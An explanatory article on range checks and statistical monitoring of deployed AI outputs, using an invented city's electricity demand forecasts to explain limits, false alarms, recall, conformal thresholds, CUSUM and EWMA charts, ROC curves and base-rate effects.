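# Range checks on the outputs of deployed AI systems, and the failures they miss

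## What it means for an output to be out of range

A range check flags a system's output when some measurement of it falls outside limits that people chose in advance. Engineers used such checks on sensor readings and reported figures long before anyone applied them to machine learning. On an AI system, the measurement may be the output itself, such as a numerical forecast, or a property of the output, such as the length of a chatbot's reply or the confidence score a classifier attaches to its answer. The check is easy to run because it needs only a number and its limits, not a second model or the right answer.

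Once a system is in use, the correct answers needed to check its outputs often come late, cost a lot to obtain or never come at all. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this as one of several reasons for monitoring a system after its release. Another is that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens in real use. The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs, so a passed test does not settle what the system will do next time.

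Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops held in 2025 and on 87 papers, so their report collects practitioners' views rather than measurements. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a correction or a review, which is close to asking for range checks, though one added that the plan for responding to an anomaly is often unclear. Monitoring of any kind seems rare, at least in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a 2025 position paper, cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

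### Quantity, range, action

In an invented city, a model forecasts electricity demand for each coming hour, in megawatts (MW), from the calendar, the time of day and a feed of temperature readings. A check accepts any forecast from 470 to 830 MW.

The forecast is the monitored quantity, meaning the number being checked. The expected range is the set of values that pass the check, and each end of the range is a limit. When the monitored quantity is a single score with one cut-off, the limit is usually called a threshold. The city's engineers might have based their limits on past demand or the capacity of the lines, but either way they set them before the forecast arrived.

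The last part of a range check is the response to a flagged forecast. The software can block the forecast or clamp it, replacing the value with the nearest limit. It can also fall back to a simpler forecast, such as yesterday's demand at the same hour, hold the case for a person, or log the flag and let the forecast through. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the literature on monitors for systems such as self-driving cars deals with detecting unsafe predictions, although a safety monitor also has to trigger a corrective action.

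The effect of a range check depends partly on what is done with the values it flags, as a check on US electricity data shows. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects hourly demand figures from the country's regional grid operators. These figures are reported rather than produced by an AI model, but the same logic applies. *Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation* (Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues, 2020) explains that the EIA treats a value as anomalous if it is missing, negative, zero, or at least 1.5 times the highest demand the operator had ever reported. When the EIA adds up regional totals, it replaces an anomalous value with the operator's own forecast for that hour, if that forecast is trustworthy. Otherwise it uses demand from the previous hour or, failing that, from the same hour of the previous day. If all of these are also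 missing or anomalous, the hour in effect counts as zero, a value the check itself would have flagged.

Catalyst Cooperative's *Timeseries Imputation* describes a more careful way to substitute values in the same kind of data. The software replaces each flagged value with an estimate, but it keeps the original and attaches a code for the reason, so a user who distrusts the estimate can restore the original.

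In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues recommended a similar check, which they called "action limits", for AI systems that act on the world, such as those that bid on items or mark messages as spam. They said the limits should be wide enough to avoid false alarms, and that a system hitting one should trigger an alert and bring in a person. They also warned that relying on a person to answer alerts is brittle when time is short. An hourly demand forecast leaves little time for a person to respond.

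### Where a check can sit

A range check can monitor quantities other than the final output. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), European aviation guidance distinguishes between runtime monitoring of the input, the output, and the model's internal representation of the situation.

A check on the input would reject a temperature reading of 95 °C before the city's model ran. Such a check is easy to build and maintain because it is independent of the model, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate which inputs will make a model fail without looking at that model. A check inside the model looks at activations, the values that the units of a neural network compute for a given input. The simplest case is a check on one output, which here must fall between 470 and 830 MW.

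The monitored quantity can also be a statistic over many outputs. The Alan Turing Institute gives the example of a content moderation system that starts to flag far more or far fewer posts than usual. The total can change even if each decision looks normal. Sculley and colleagues suggested comparing the distribution of a model's predictions with the distribution of observed outcomes, and called a mismatch "prediction bias". They found this check surprisingly useful, but acknowledged that a model that ignored its inputs and always predicted the average would pass it. The check also requires observed outcomes, so it comes too late to stop the first bad forecast.

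Checking a sequence of values can catch errors that checking each value alone would miss. Ruggles and colleagues built screening rules for four years of hourly demand data from 54 grid operators. One rule flagged the third and later hours of any run of identical values, a common sign of a reporting fault. It flagged 3,861 hours, while the rule against negative and zero values flagged 863 and the rule against values at least ten times an operator's median flagged 170. A repeated value can be an ordinary level of demand, so limits on its size would miss it. The rule for repeated values also flagged some hours that were fine.

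### Four cases

Back in the invented city, suppose that a forecast counts as wrong when it misses actual demand by more than 5%.

A software update changes the units in which the program reports the model's forecast, from megawatts to hundreds of kilowatts. A forecast of 650 MW now arrives as 6,500, and the range check correctly flags it.

In July a heat wave brings temperatures higher than any in the model's training data. The model forecasts demand of 860 MW, which turns out to be correct, but the check flags this forecast too. A flag on an acceptable output is called a false alarm. If the software only logs the flag, the false alarm takes up a few minutes of someone's time. If the software clamps the forecast, it introduces an error by lowering a correct 860 MW to 830, and the operator plans for 30 MW too little.

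Most hours look like neither of these. The model forecasts 640 MW, demand comes to about 640, and nothing happens.

Then the temperature feed gets stuck and repeats last week's readings. Last week was mild, but this week is hot, so the model forecasts 610 MW for an hour in which the city uses 740 MW. It continues to make errors of this kind for two days. Every forecast would have suited last week's weather, so they all fall between 470 and 830 MW and the check flags none of them. This is a missed failure, meaning one that no check flagged.

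Errors that look this ordinary can last a long time. From February 2023 until a correction due on 11 December 2024, California's grid operator, CAISO, displayed a forecast of net load that was 40 to 586 MW too low. Net load is roughly the demand left after renewable generation. CAISO's *Correction to Net Load Forecast on Today’s Outlook effective 12/11/24* (2024) attributes the error to a calculation that wrongly counted extra megawatts as renewable, and not to an AI model, but a wrong number that looks reasonable poses the same problem whatever produced it.

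We can calculate the standard measures of a check by counting the cases over a month. Suppose the month has 720 hourly forecasts, of which 6 have the unit error, 4 are correct but above 830 MW during the heat wave, 48 come from the stuck feed, and 662 are ordinary and correct.

- The **false alarm rate** is the share of acceptable outputs that the check flags. There were 666 acceptable forecasts and it flagged 4 of them, or 0.6%.
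- **Recall** is the share of failures that the check flags. There were 54 failures and it flagged 6, or 11%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are failures. There were 10 flags and 6 were failures, or 60%.

The check was right in 668 of 720 hours (93%), but it missed almost nine in ten failures. The accuracy is high only because most hours are uneventful, so it is a poor measure of how the check performs when something goes wrong.

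Recall is also the hardest of these figures to obtain. Someone can measure precision by looking into ten flags, but measuring recall requires knowing about the failures that the check didn't flag. The city can learn of those only because its meters record actual demand an hour later. A team that never receives the correct answers can count the flags its check raised but can't tell which failures it missed.

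### Outside the range, unlike past data, wrong

Being flagged, being strange and being mistaken are separate properties of an output, as the four cases show.

| Case | Forecast (MW) | Actual demand (MW) | Outside the range? | Inputs unlike past data? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit error | 6,500 | 650 | yes | no | yes |
| Heat wave | 860 | 860 | yes | yes | no |
| Ordinary hour | 640 | 640 | no | no | no |
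| Stuck temperature feed | 610 | 740 | no | no | yes |

The technical term for "unlike past data" is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different distribution than the data engineers used to build the model or the check. The heat wave is a clear example. The stuck feed is less clear because the answer depends on whether one looks at single hours or whole weeks. Each hour's reading is a temperature the city has often had, but comparing the two weeks would show that they are identical. The table is based on single hours.

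An in-range failure is a wrong or harmful output for which every monitored quantity stays within its limits. A novel failure is one of a kind that the designers of the checks had neither seen nor foreseen. The stuck feed is an in-range failure whether or not it was also novel. The unit error may have been novel too, but the check still caught it, because a limit on the size of a forecast does not depend on a list of the ways a forecast can go wrong. This is the best argument for range checks, but it applies only to failures that push the monitored quantity past its limit.

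Researchers have argued for some years over what a monitor for machine vision should detect. Much of the field worked on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, reasoning that neural networks do well on data like their training data and badly elsewhere. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) objected in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is the wrong target. In their experiments on popular datasets, very good OOD detection scores could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by those scores did not identify the ones best at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is OOD. According to the same paper, even a model's training data often contains examples that the model gets wrong.

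Errors on ordinary inputs are common. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was right on close to 91% of test images. It was therefore wrong on about one in eleven, even though researchers assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the training set.

A more recent paper on aircraft landing systems, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate type of monitor for each of three questions: whether the system is within the operating conditions its designers specified, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether this particular model is likely to fail on that input. A range check on temperature or altitude can settle the first question because someone has written the limits down. The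 question about failure matters most, but no monitor can check for failure directly at the moment of output, because that would require the correct answer, so every check relies on a substitute.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* describes a case that checks on image validity and output confidence can miss. A camera image can look valid, and the model can return a numerically confident output, even though the internal features it normally relies on for that output are absent. The paper proposes checking for those features directly and discarding the prediction when they are missing.

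## How the limits are set

The engineers in the invented city could set their limits using physics, past values, a statistical formula or tests of where the model starts to fail. Each method rests on different assumptions, which determine how many false alarms to expect but usually not how many failures the check will catch.

### Bounds that hold by definition

Some limits rule out impossible values. A city's demand can't be negative, and the probabilities a classifier gives to a set of mutually exclusive classes must sum to one. Setting these limits requires no past data, and as long as they are correct, every flag marks a real error.

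Bounds are easy to get slightly wrong, though. If the city's program subtracts rooftop solar output from demand, the result can legitimately drop below zero on a sunny day. Computers round their arithmetic, so a check that probabilities sum to one needs a small tolerance. Programs also have a special value for undefined results, "not a number" or NaN, and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something is false. A check written as "flag the forecast if it is below 470 or above 830" therefore accepts NaN, while "accept the forecast only if it is between 470 and 830" rejects it. The documentation for the data validation library of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, lists separate checks for NaN and infinite values alongside the minimum and maximum.

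These bounds are weak because they usually lie far from ordinary values. A forecast of 50 MW would be absurd for the city, but it would pass a check for negative values. Many classifiers also end with a step that forces their probabilities to sum to one, so checking the sum can catch a software fault but not a bad prediction.

### The smallest and largest past values

A tighter range runs from the smallest to the largest of *m* past forecasts that turned out to be correct. Its false alarm rate can be derived in a few steps.

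Suppose the next correct forecast comes from the same continuous distribution as the *m* old ones, and all of them are independent. Sort the *m* + 1 values from smallest to largest. Nothing distinguishes the new value from the others, so it has the same chance, 1/(*m* + 1), of landing in each position. It lies outside the old range only if it comes first or last, so

P(new value outside the old range) = 2/(*m* + 1).

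If the limits are the lowest and highest of n past values, the chance that the next value falls outside them is 2/(n + 1), provided every ordering of the values is equally likely. With 19 past values, the chance is 10%. With 31 days of hourly forecasts, or 744 values, it is 2/745, about 0.27%. The shape of the distribution makes no difference. If the program rounds its forecasts to whole megawatts, ties can occur, which can only lower the chance.

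The figure is an average over all the samples the engineers might have collected, so the range they end up with may have a higher or lower false alarm rate. With 744 values, there is about a 9% chance that its true rate is more than twice the average.

A bigger problem is that the extreme values in a record are often mistakes. If one unit error of 6,500 MW stays in the history, it becomes the upper limit, and the check will accept the same error next time. The EIA's rule has the same weakness, because it also depends on the highest figure reported so far. The range also never narrows as the record grows, so over the years the check raises fewer false alarms and catches fewer failures.

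### Control limits

The city could have set its limits with a formula that factories use: the mean of past values plus or minus three standard deviations. If the city's past forecasts have a mean of 650 MW and a standard deviation of 60 MW, the limits are 650 − 180 = 470 MW and 650 + 180 = 830 MW. In *Beyond the Statistics*, Schaeffers (2026) traces these "three-sigma" limits to Walter Shewhart and writes that they have been the foundation of statistical quality control for nearly a century. He also reports that a car industry manual published in July 2026 changes how engineers should calculate control limits.

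NIST's *What are Control Charts?* explains that the placement of the limits determines the risk of searching for a cause that doesn't exist. If the values follow a normal distribution and the limits are three standard deviations from the mean, 0.135% of values fall beyond each limit, or 0.27% in total. NIST calls the customary false alarm rate of about two in a thousand purely arbitrary. A plant willing to investigate more false alarms could choose one in a hundred.

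Quality engineers often describe a check by its average run length, the mean number of values up to and including the first flag. If each value independently has probability *p* of a flag, the average run length is 1/*p*. For the city this is 1/0.0027, or about 370 correct forecasts, so a false alarm occurs roughly every 15 days on average. Half of the gaps between false alarms are shorter than about 11 days, and there is a 6% chance of a false alarm on the first day.

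All of this assumes that the values are independent and normally distributed, and that the engineers know their mean and standard deviation. If the distribution has heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are more common, the false alarm rate goes up. For example, Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom has a similar bell shape, but if we scale it to the same standard deviation of 60 MW, 1.3% of its values lie outside the limits. The city would then get a false alarm about every three days instead of every 15. For a distribution of unknown shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most one value in nine lies more than three standard deviations from the mean.

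Three-sigma limits work poorly for skewed quantities. If the lengths of a chatbot's replies follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 words, the standard deviation is also 200, so the limits are −400 and 800 words. The check flags one acceptable reply in 55 for being too long and can never flag a reply for being too short, even an empty one. NIST gives a similar example with counts that follow a Poisson distribution and average 0.8. The chance of exceeding the upper limit is 0.9%, nine times the intended 0.1%, and the lower limit is negative, so no count can fall below it.

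The formula can also produce limits that are far too wide. A quantity that rises and falls in a smooth daily wave stays within about 1.4 standard deviations of its mean, so three-sigma limits would never flag a correct value but would accept many wrong ones.

Demand in one hour is usually close to demand in the hour before, so the assumption of independence fails. Suppose forecasts are normally distributed and each has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, in the simplest model where only the previous hour matters. The check still flags 0.27% of correct forecasts in the long run, or one every 15 days on average. But after a forecast above the upper limit, the next one has about a 45% chance of being above it too. The false alarms therefore arrive in bunches, on average one bunch every 28 days, so the 15-day figure is a poor guide to how often the alarm will interrupt someone.

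Correlation distorts the limits much more if the software estimates the standard deviation from the differences between neighbouring values. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* describes a similar method in the statistics package SAS. With a correlation of 0.9, neighbouring hours differ little, so the estimate is about 60 × √(1 − 0.9) = 19 MW. The limits become 593 and 707 MW, and the check flags about a third of correct forecasts.

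Errors in the history, by contrast, widen the limits. If the engineers leave six unit errors of 6,500 MW in a record of 720 hours, the mean rises to 699 MW and the standard deviation to 535 MW. The new limits are −906 and 2,304 MW. The check would still flag the next unit error, but it would accept a forecast of 2,000 MW or zero. The median, which Ruggles and colleagues used in one of their screening rules, would hardly change.

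### Conformal limits

Conformal methods replace the normal distribution with a rule based on ranks, much like the argument for the smallest and largest values. The engineers collect *n* acceptable past outputs, called the calibration set, and give each one a score that is higher the more unusual it is. For the city, the score could be a forecast's distance from 650 MW. They also choose a tolerable false alarm rate, α. The threshold is then the *k*-th smallest score, where

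*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

The check flags a new output if its score is above the threshold. With 999 past outputs and α = 1%, *k* is 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score.

A new acceptable output has at most an α chance of being flagged, whatever the distribution of the scores and however small the calibration set. This is because the new score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the sorted list (ties can only reduce the flags), and it exceeds the threshold only in the top *n* + 1 − *k* of them. In the example, that is 10 places out of 1,000, or exactly 1%. If *k* is larger than *n*, no past score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the check must accept everything. A 1% false alarm rate therefore needs at least 99 past outputs, and the three-sigma rate of 0.27% needs at least 370.

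The argument assumes that the old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent values from a single distribution are exchangeable, but a year of hourly demand is not, because shuffling the hours would destroy the daily cycle and scatter the heat waves. If the calibration set comes from spring and the check runs in July, the 1% guarantee no longer holds.

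Even when the assumption holds, the 1% is an average across conditions. The check might flag no forecasts at night and 5% of those on hot afternoons. The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration outputs, the true rate for a given threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points around 1%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover failures. If the score were a random number unrelated to the output, scores would still be exchangeable, so the threshold would flag 1% of acceptable outputs, as guaranteed, but also only 1% of failures. How well a conformal check catches failures depends on whether they get higher scores than acceptable outputs, which someone has to test on real failures.

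### Limits from tests of the model

Engineers can also set a limit by finding where the model stops working. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, did this for a Renault factory where a model judges photographs of welds on rear axles. With Renault's staff, they identified image brightness and blur as the two conditions that most affected the model. They then altered images, measured the model's performance on them and set the limits where performance dropped sharply.

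The French testing laboratory LNE evaluated the resulting checks on 11,000 images. Depending on the type of distortion, recall was between 0.90 and 1.0 and precision between 0.68 and 0.79, so between a fifth and a third of the flags were false alarms. LNE counted a flag as correct if the image had medium or heavy distortion, whether or not the model had misjudged the weld. The results show that the checks detect distorted images, but not what share of the model's mistakes they would catch.

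### Limits that depend on context

A single pair of limits has to allow a forecast of 610 MW on a hot afternoon because that level of demand is normal on a mild one. The city could instead compare each forecast with demand at the same hour on similar days. If demand on comparable hot afternoons has averaged 735 MW with a standard deviation of 25 MW, three-sigma limits for that hour are 660 and 810 MW. The check would then flag the 610 MW forecast that the stuck temperature feed produced.

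This works only if the check and the model get the temperature from different sources. If the check uses the same stuck feed, it will compare 610 MW with the figures for mild afternoons and accept it. One of the design principles that Kaakai and Raffi list from their industrial partners is that a monitor should not share a cause of failure with the model it monitors.

Narrower comparisons also leave less data for each limit. Suppose the engineers divide a year of 8,760 hours by hour of the day, by working day or day off, and into five temperature bands. They get 240 groups averaging about 36 hours each. If each group's limits are its smallest and largest values, the false alarm rate is 2/37, or 5.4%, which means more than one false alarm a day. Some groups, such as hot nights on public holidays, may have almost no data.

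Engineers often get around this by pooling the groups. The software subtracts the average demand on similar days from the forecast, and one pair of limits then applies to the difference at any hour. If the standard deviation still varies between seasons, the engineers can divide each difference by the standard deviation for its season. A record heat wave has no similar days in the past, so the software should flag the forecast as having nothing to compare it with.

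### Small shifts that last

Three-sigma limits are slow to detect a small change that persists, because each value on its own still looks normal. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become too large to be chance. The version in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* first converts each value *x* into standard deviations from the normal mean, *y* = (*x* − mean)/standard deviation. It then keeps two running sums, both starting at zero:

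- high sum = the larger of 0 and (previous high sum + *y* − *k*)
- low sum = the larger of 0 and (previous low sum − *y* − *k*)

The check raises an alert when either sum exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up in the sums, and engineers usually set it to half the size of the shift they want to detect. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the chart is tuned to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

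Suppose that each day the city averages the difference between its forecasts and demand on similar past days. Normally this average has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 MW, so its three-sigma limits are −30 and +30 MW. On day 4 a technician miscalibrates a temperature sensor, and the forecasts run about 15 MW low from then on.

| Day | Daily difference (MW) | *y* | Low sum |
|---|---|---|---|
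| 1 | +4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −7 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | +2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −12 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | −19 | −1.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 | −8 | −0.8 | 2.4 |
| 7 | −21 | −2.1 | 4.0 |
| 8 | −14 | −1.4 | 4.9 |
| 9 | −17 | −1.7 | 6.1 |

On day 5, for example, the calculation is 0.7 + 1.9 − 0.5 = 2.1. The sum passes 5 on day 9, the sixth day of the fault, although no single difference came near −30 MW. In the table, the sum was last at zero on day 3, which suggests that the fault began on day 4. The average difference since then, −15 MW, is an estimate of the fault's size.

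The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, does a similar job by averaging past values and giving more weight to recent ones. Each new average is λ times the latest value plus (1 − λ) times the previous average, where λ is a number above 0 and at most 1. According to Montana State University, the chart is a Shewhart chart at λ = 1 and behaves much like a CUSUM when λ is near 0. Averages vary less than single values, so they need narrower limits. For the city's daily differences and λ = 0.2, the limits settle at about 9.8 MW either side of zero. The average in the example passes its limit on day 8, a day before the CUSUM passes its own.

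*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average run lengths of the three methods for independent, normal values:

| Lasting shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Three-sigma limits | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms only) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

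The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 values on average, compared with 44 for three-sigma limits, and it raises fewer false alarms. Three-sigma limits are slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so engineers often run both. After a repair, they can start the sums at *h*/2 instead of zero in case the repair failed. This cuts the average delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 values to 6.4, while the average number of values between false alarms drops only from 465 to 430.

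Correlation affects these charts too. A CUSUM of the city's raw hourly forecasts would climb during every warm week, because high hours follow one another even when nothing is wrong with the system. The example uses daily differences from similar days to remove most of this correlation, and the published run lengths apply only to the extent that this works.

### Limits in software

Data validation tools for machine learning record the limits in a schema, a file that describes what each column of data should contain. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes such a system at Google, where hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. A limit in a schema can be a list of permitted words instead of a numeric range. One team discovered that a text feature was in lower case in live data but in mixed case in the training data, so the model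 was receiving values it had not been trained on.

TensorFlow Data Validation is the open-source library that came out of this work. According to its documentation, it compares summary statistics of a batch of data with the schema, so it reports that the largest value in the batch was over the limit, but the user has to find the record. It can also flag a column whose distribution has moved further than a threshold the user chooses. For columns of text, one measure of this movement is the largest change in the share of any single value. If "cloudy" goes from 20% of the records to 35%, the measure is at least 0.15.

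Writing every limit by hand takes a lot of work, since a large data set can have thousands of columns. Amazon's library Deequ can suggest limits. *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* describes algorithms that derive thresholds from past measurements of data quality, and tools that profile a data set and then propose constraints. Any errors or other problems in the data used to suggest limits carry over into those limits.

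Schemas work well for tables, but it's hard to write one for the pixels of a photograph. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposes short programs that check a model's outputs for signs of error. One flags a car that disappears from a video and reappears a moment later. Another flags a disagreement between a self-driving car's camera and its laser scanner. A third flags a heart monitor's classification that switches to another rhythm and back within 30 seconds. That limit is based on a cardiology guideline that requires at least 30 seconds of signal to detect one rhythm disorder.

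Kang and colleagues checked 50 random flags from each of six assertions and found that 88% to 100% marked real errors by the model. Some of these errors had higher confidence scores than about 94% of all the model's detections, so a threshold on low confidence would have missed them. This is good evidence that simple rules can be precise, though the news footage for one assertion came from recordings already known to be problematic, which makes high precision easier to reach. The sample also contains only flagged outputs, so it gives no estimate of recall. For example, it would not include a pedestrian missed by both the camera and the laser scanner, because the assertion that compares them only flags disagreements.

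Newer tools also monitor generative AI. Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market of proprietary and open-source products, but find that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage.

### Limits that go stale

Limits can become outdated when conditions change. Suppose the city grows and average demand rises from 650 to 700 MW, with the same standard deviation. If nobody updates the limits, the upper one is now about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the check flags 1.5% of correct forecasts, or about one every three days. The check also becomes less sensitive to forecasts that are too low, because it now flags them only when they fall 230 MW below the average.

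The software can refit the limits automatically, for example every night from the last 30 days of forecasts. The limits then follow the city's growth, but they also follow a slow fault. If a degrading sensor makes the forecasts fall by 1 MW a day, after 100 days they are 100 MW too low. But they are only about 15 MW, or a quarter of a standard deviation, below the average of the last 30 days, because that average has been falling too. The refitted check therefore flags hardly more forecasts than it would without the fault, while the original limits would by now flag about 9% of forecasts as too low.

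Once the software refits the limits, the check compares new forecasts with last month's rather than with those from a period when the model worked. A conformal threshold doesn't prevent this. If the software refits the threshold on a month of wrong forecasts with α = 1%, the conformal guarantee still holds, so the check will flag at most about 1% of further forecasts that are wrong in the same way.

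TensorFlow Data Validation can compare the current batch of data with an earlier batch (a drift check) or with the training data (a skew check). If the share of one value rises by one percentage point a day and both thresholds are set at five points, a drift check between consecutive days never flags the change, while a skew check flags it within a week. But the skew check also flags legitimate growth, so someone has to decide whether the world or the system has changed. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as an open challenge in monitoring.

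The city can reduce the danger by refitting only on forecasts that its meters have confirmed, and by keeping the old limits on record so that an engineer can see how far they have moved. The meters make checking the forecasts cheap, but a team whose system never receives correct answers would have to pay people to judge a sample of its outputs before each refit.

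## False alarms against missed failures

Moving any limit to reduce false alarms usually increases missed failures. Suppose the city's engineers compare each hourly forecast with average demand on similar days and flag any forecast that falls too far below that average. For acceptable forecasts, the difference follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 MW. A software fault sometimes lowers a forecast by a further 75 MW. In a month of 720 hours, the fault affects 20 forecasts, and the other 700 are acceptable.

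| Distance below similar days that triggers a flag | False alarm rate | Recall | False alarms a month | Missed failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 16% | 98% | 111 | 0.5 |
| 50 MW | 2.3% | 84% | 16 | 3 |
| 75 MW | 0.13% | 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 100 MW | 0.003% | 16% | 0.02 | 17 |

Every row has errors because the two groups overlap. An acceptable forecast is occasionally 50 MW low, and a faulty one is sometimes only 40 MW low. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the engineers need to monitor a quantity that separates the groups better. If the fault lasts for hours and the differences are independent, the average of four hourly differences has a standard deviation of 12.5 MW. A limit at 37.5 MW then gives a false alarm rate of 0.13% and a recall of 99.9%, but the check needs four hours of faulty forecasts to reach that recall.

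### ROC curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate, with one point for every possible threshold. It starts at a threshold where the check flags nothing and ends at one where it flags everything. A score unrelated to failure gives a straight diagonal line, because at every threshold the check flags the same share of failures as of acceptable outputs.

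Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, called the AUROC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen acceptable output, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score, 1 for a perfect one, and 0.98 for the city's single-hour check.

AUROC can mislead because it averages over all false alarm rates, including those too high for practical use. Suppose two checks both have an AUROC of 0.90. In the first, the scores of failures and acceptable outputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, and failures score 1.8 standard deviations higher on average. In the second, 80% of failures score higher than any acceptable output, and the other 20% have the same distribution of scores as acceptable outputs. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the first check catches 10% of failures and the second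 catches 80%. The first check catches more failures than the second only at false alarm rates above about 21%.

A team choosing between these checks should therefore compare their recall at the false alarm rate it can tolerate. It still has to find the right threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* points out that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but doesn't ensure that it will be easy to find.

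### The cheapest threshold

If the engineers can put a cost on each kind of error, they can calculate where the threshold should go. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are failures, *C*<sub>F</sub> the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a missed failure. The average cost per output is

*C*<sub>F</sub> × (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate + *C*<sub>M</sub> × *p* × (1 − recall).

Now imagine lowering the threshold slightly, so that the check also flags outputs with a score of *s*. This adds some false alarms and removes some missed failures. It saves money as long as the missed failures it removes cost more than the false alarms it adds. The cheapest threshold is the score at which the two balance:

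(how common *s* is among failures) / (how common *s* is among acceptable outputs) = *C*<sub>F</sub>(1 − *p*) / (*C*<sub>M</sub> *p*).

Equivalently, the check should flag an output if its probability of being a failure, given its score, is above *C*<sub>F</sub>/(*C*<sub>F</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>). If a missed failure is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the check should flag anything with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being a failure. A single threshold on the score can do this if a more suspicious score always means a higher chance of failure.

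For the city, with 20 faulty forecasts in 720, the limit with the lowest total cost is 42 MW below similar days, which gives a recall of 91%. If the fault were a tenth as common, that limit would be 62 MW below similar days and recall would drop to 70%. The limit would loosen because there would be fewer faulty forecasts to catch and about as many acceptable ones to flag by mistake, even though each fault would do just as much damage.

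The formula needs two figures that a team may not have. One is the failure rate, which is hard to know for the same reason that recall is. The other is the cost of a false alarm. The formula treats this cost as fixed, but it grows with the number of false alarms, because people who see too many stop responding to real alarms.

### When failures are rare

Large AI systems can produce so many outputs that even a low false alarm rate creates more false alarms than people can respond to. Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, 100 of which are failures, and a check has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

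The check flags 90 of the 100 failures, but it also flags 9,999 (1%) of the 999,900 acceptable outputs. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are real failures, a precision of about 0.9%. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 336 hours, or one eight-hour day for 42 people.

In general,

precision = *p* × recall / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate).

With failures this rare, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half the flags to mark real failures at a recall of 90%, the check could raise only 90 false alarms a day, a rate of about 0.009%.

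Simply raising the threshold won't achieve this, because recall falls too. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the options are:

| False alarm rate | Recall | Real flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.015% | 50% | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| 0.0036% | 36% | 36 | 36 | 50% |

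When the threshold is set so that half the flags are real failures, the check misses almost two-thirds of all failures. Yet its AUROC is 0.995, which would look excellent in a research paper.

This argument is old in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate was what limited the usefulness of these detectors. The "fallacy" in his title is people's habit of ignoring how rare an event is when they interpret an alarm, for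 example by assuming that a 1% false alarm rate means 99% of alarms are real.

An output that passes the check can also seem safer than it is. In the example, 989,911 outputs pass and 10 of them are failures, so an output that passes has a 99.999% chance of being acceptable. That figure is high mostly because failures are rare, since any output has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable before the check runs.

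Low precision doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong. By the cost rule, a false alarm rate of 1% is the best setting in this example if a missed failure is about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be true when a review takes two minutes and a failure could injure someone. The calculation assumes that reviewers give the ten-thousandth flag of the day as much attention as the first.

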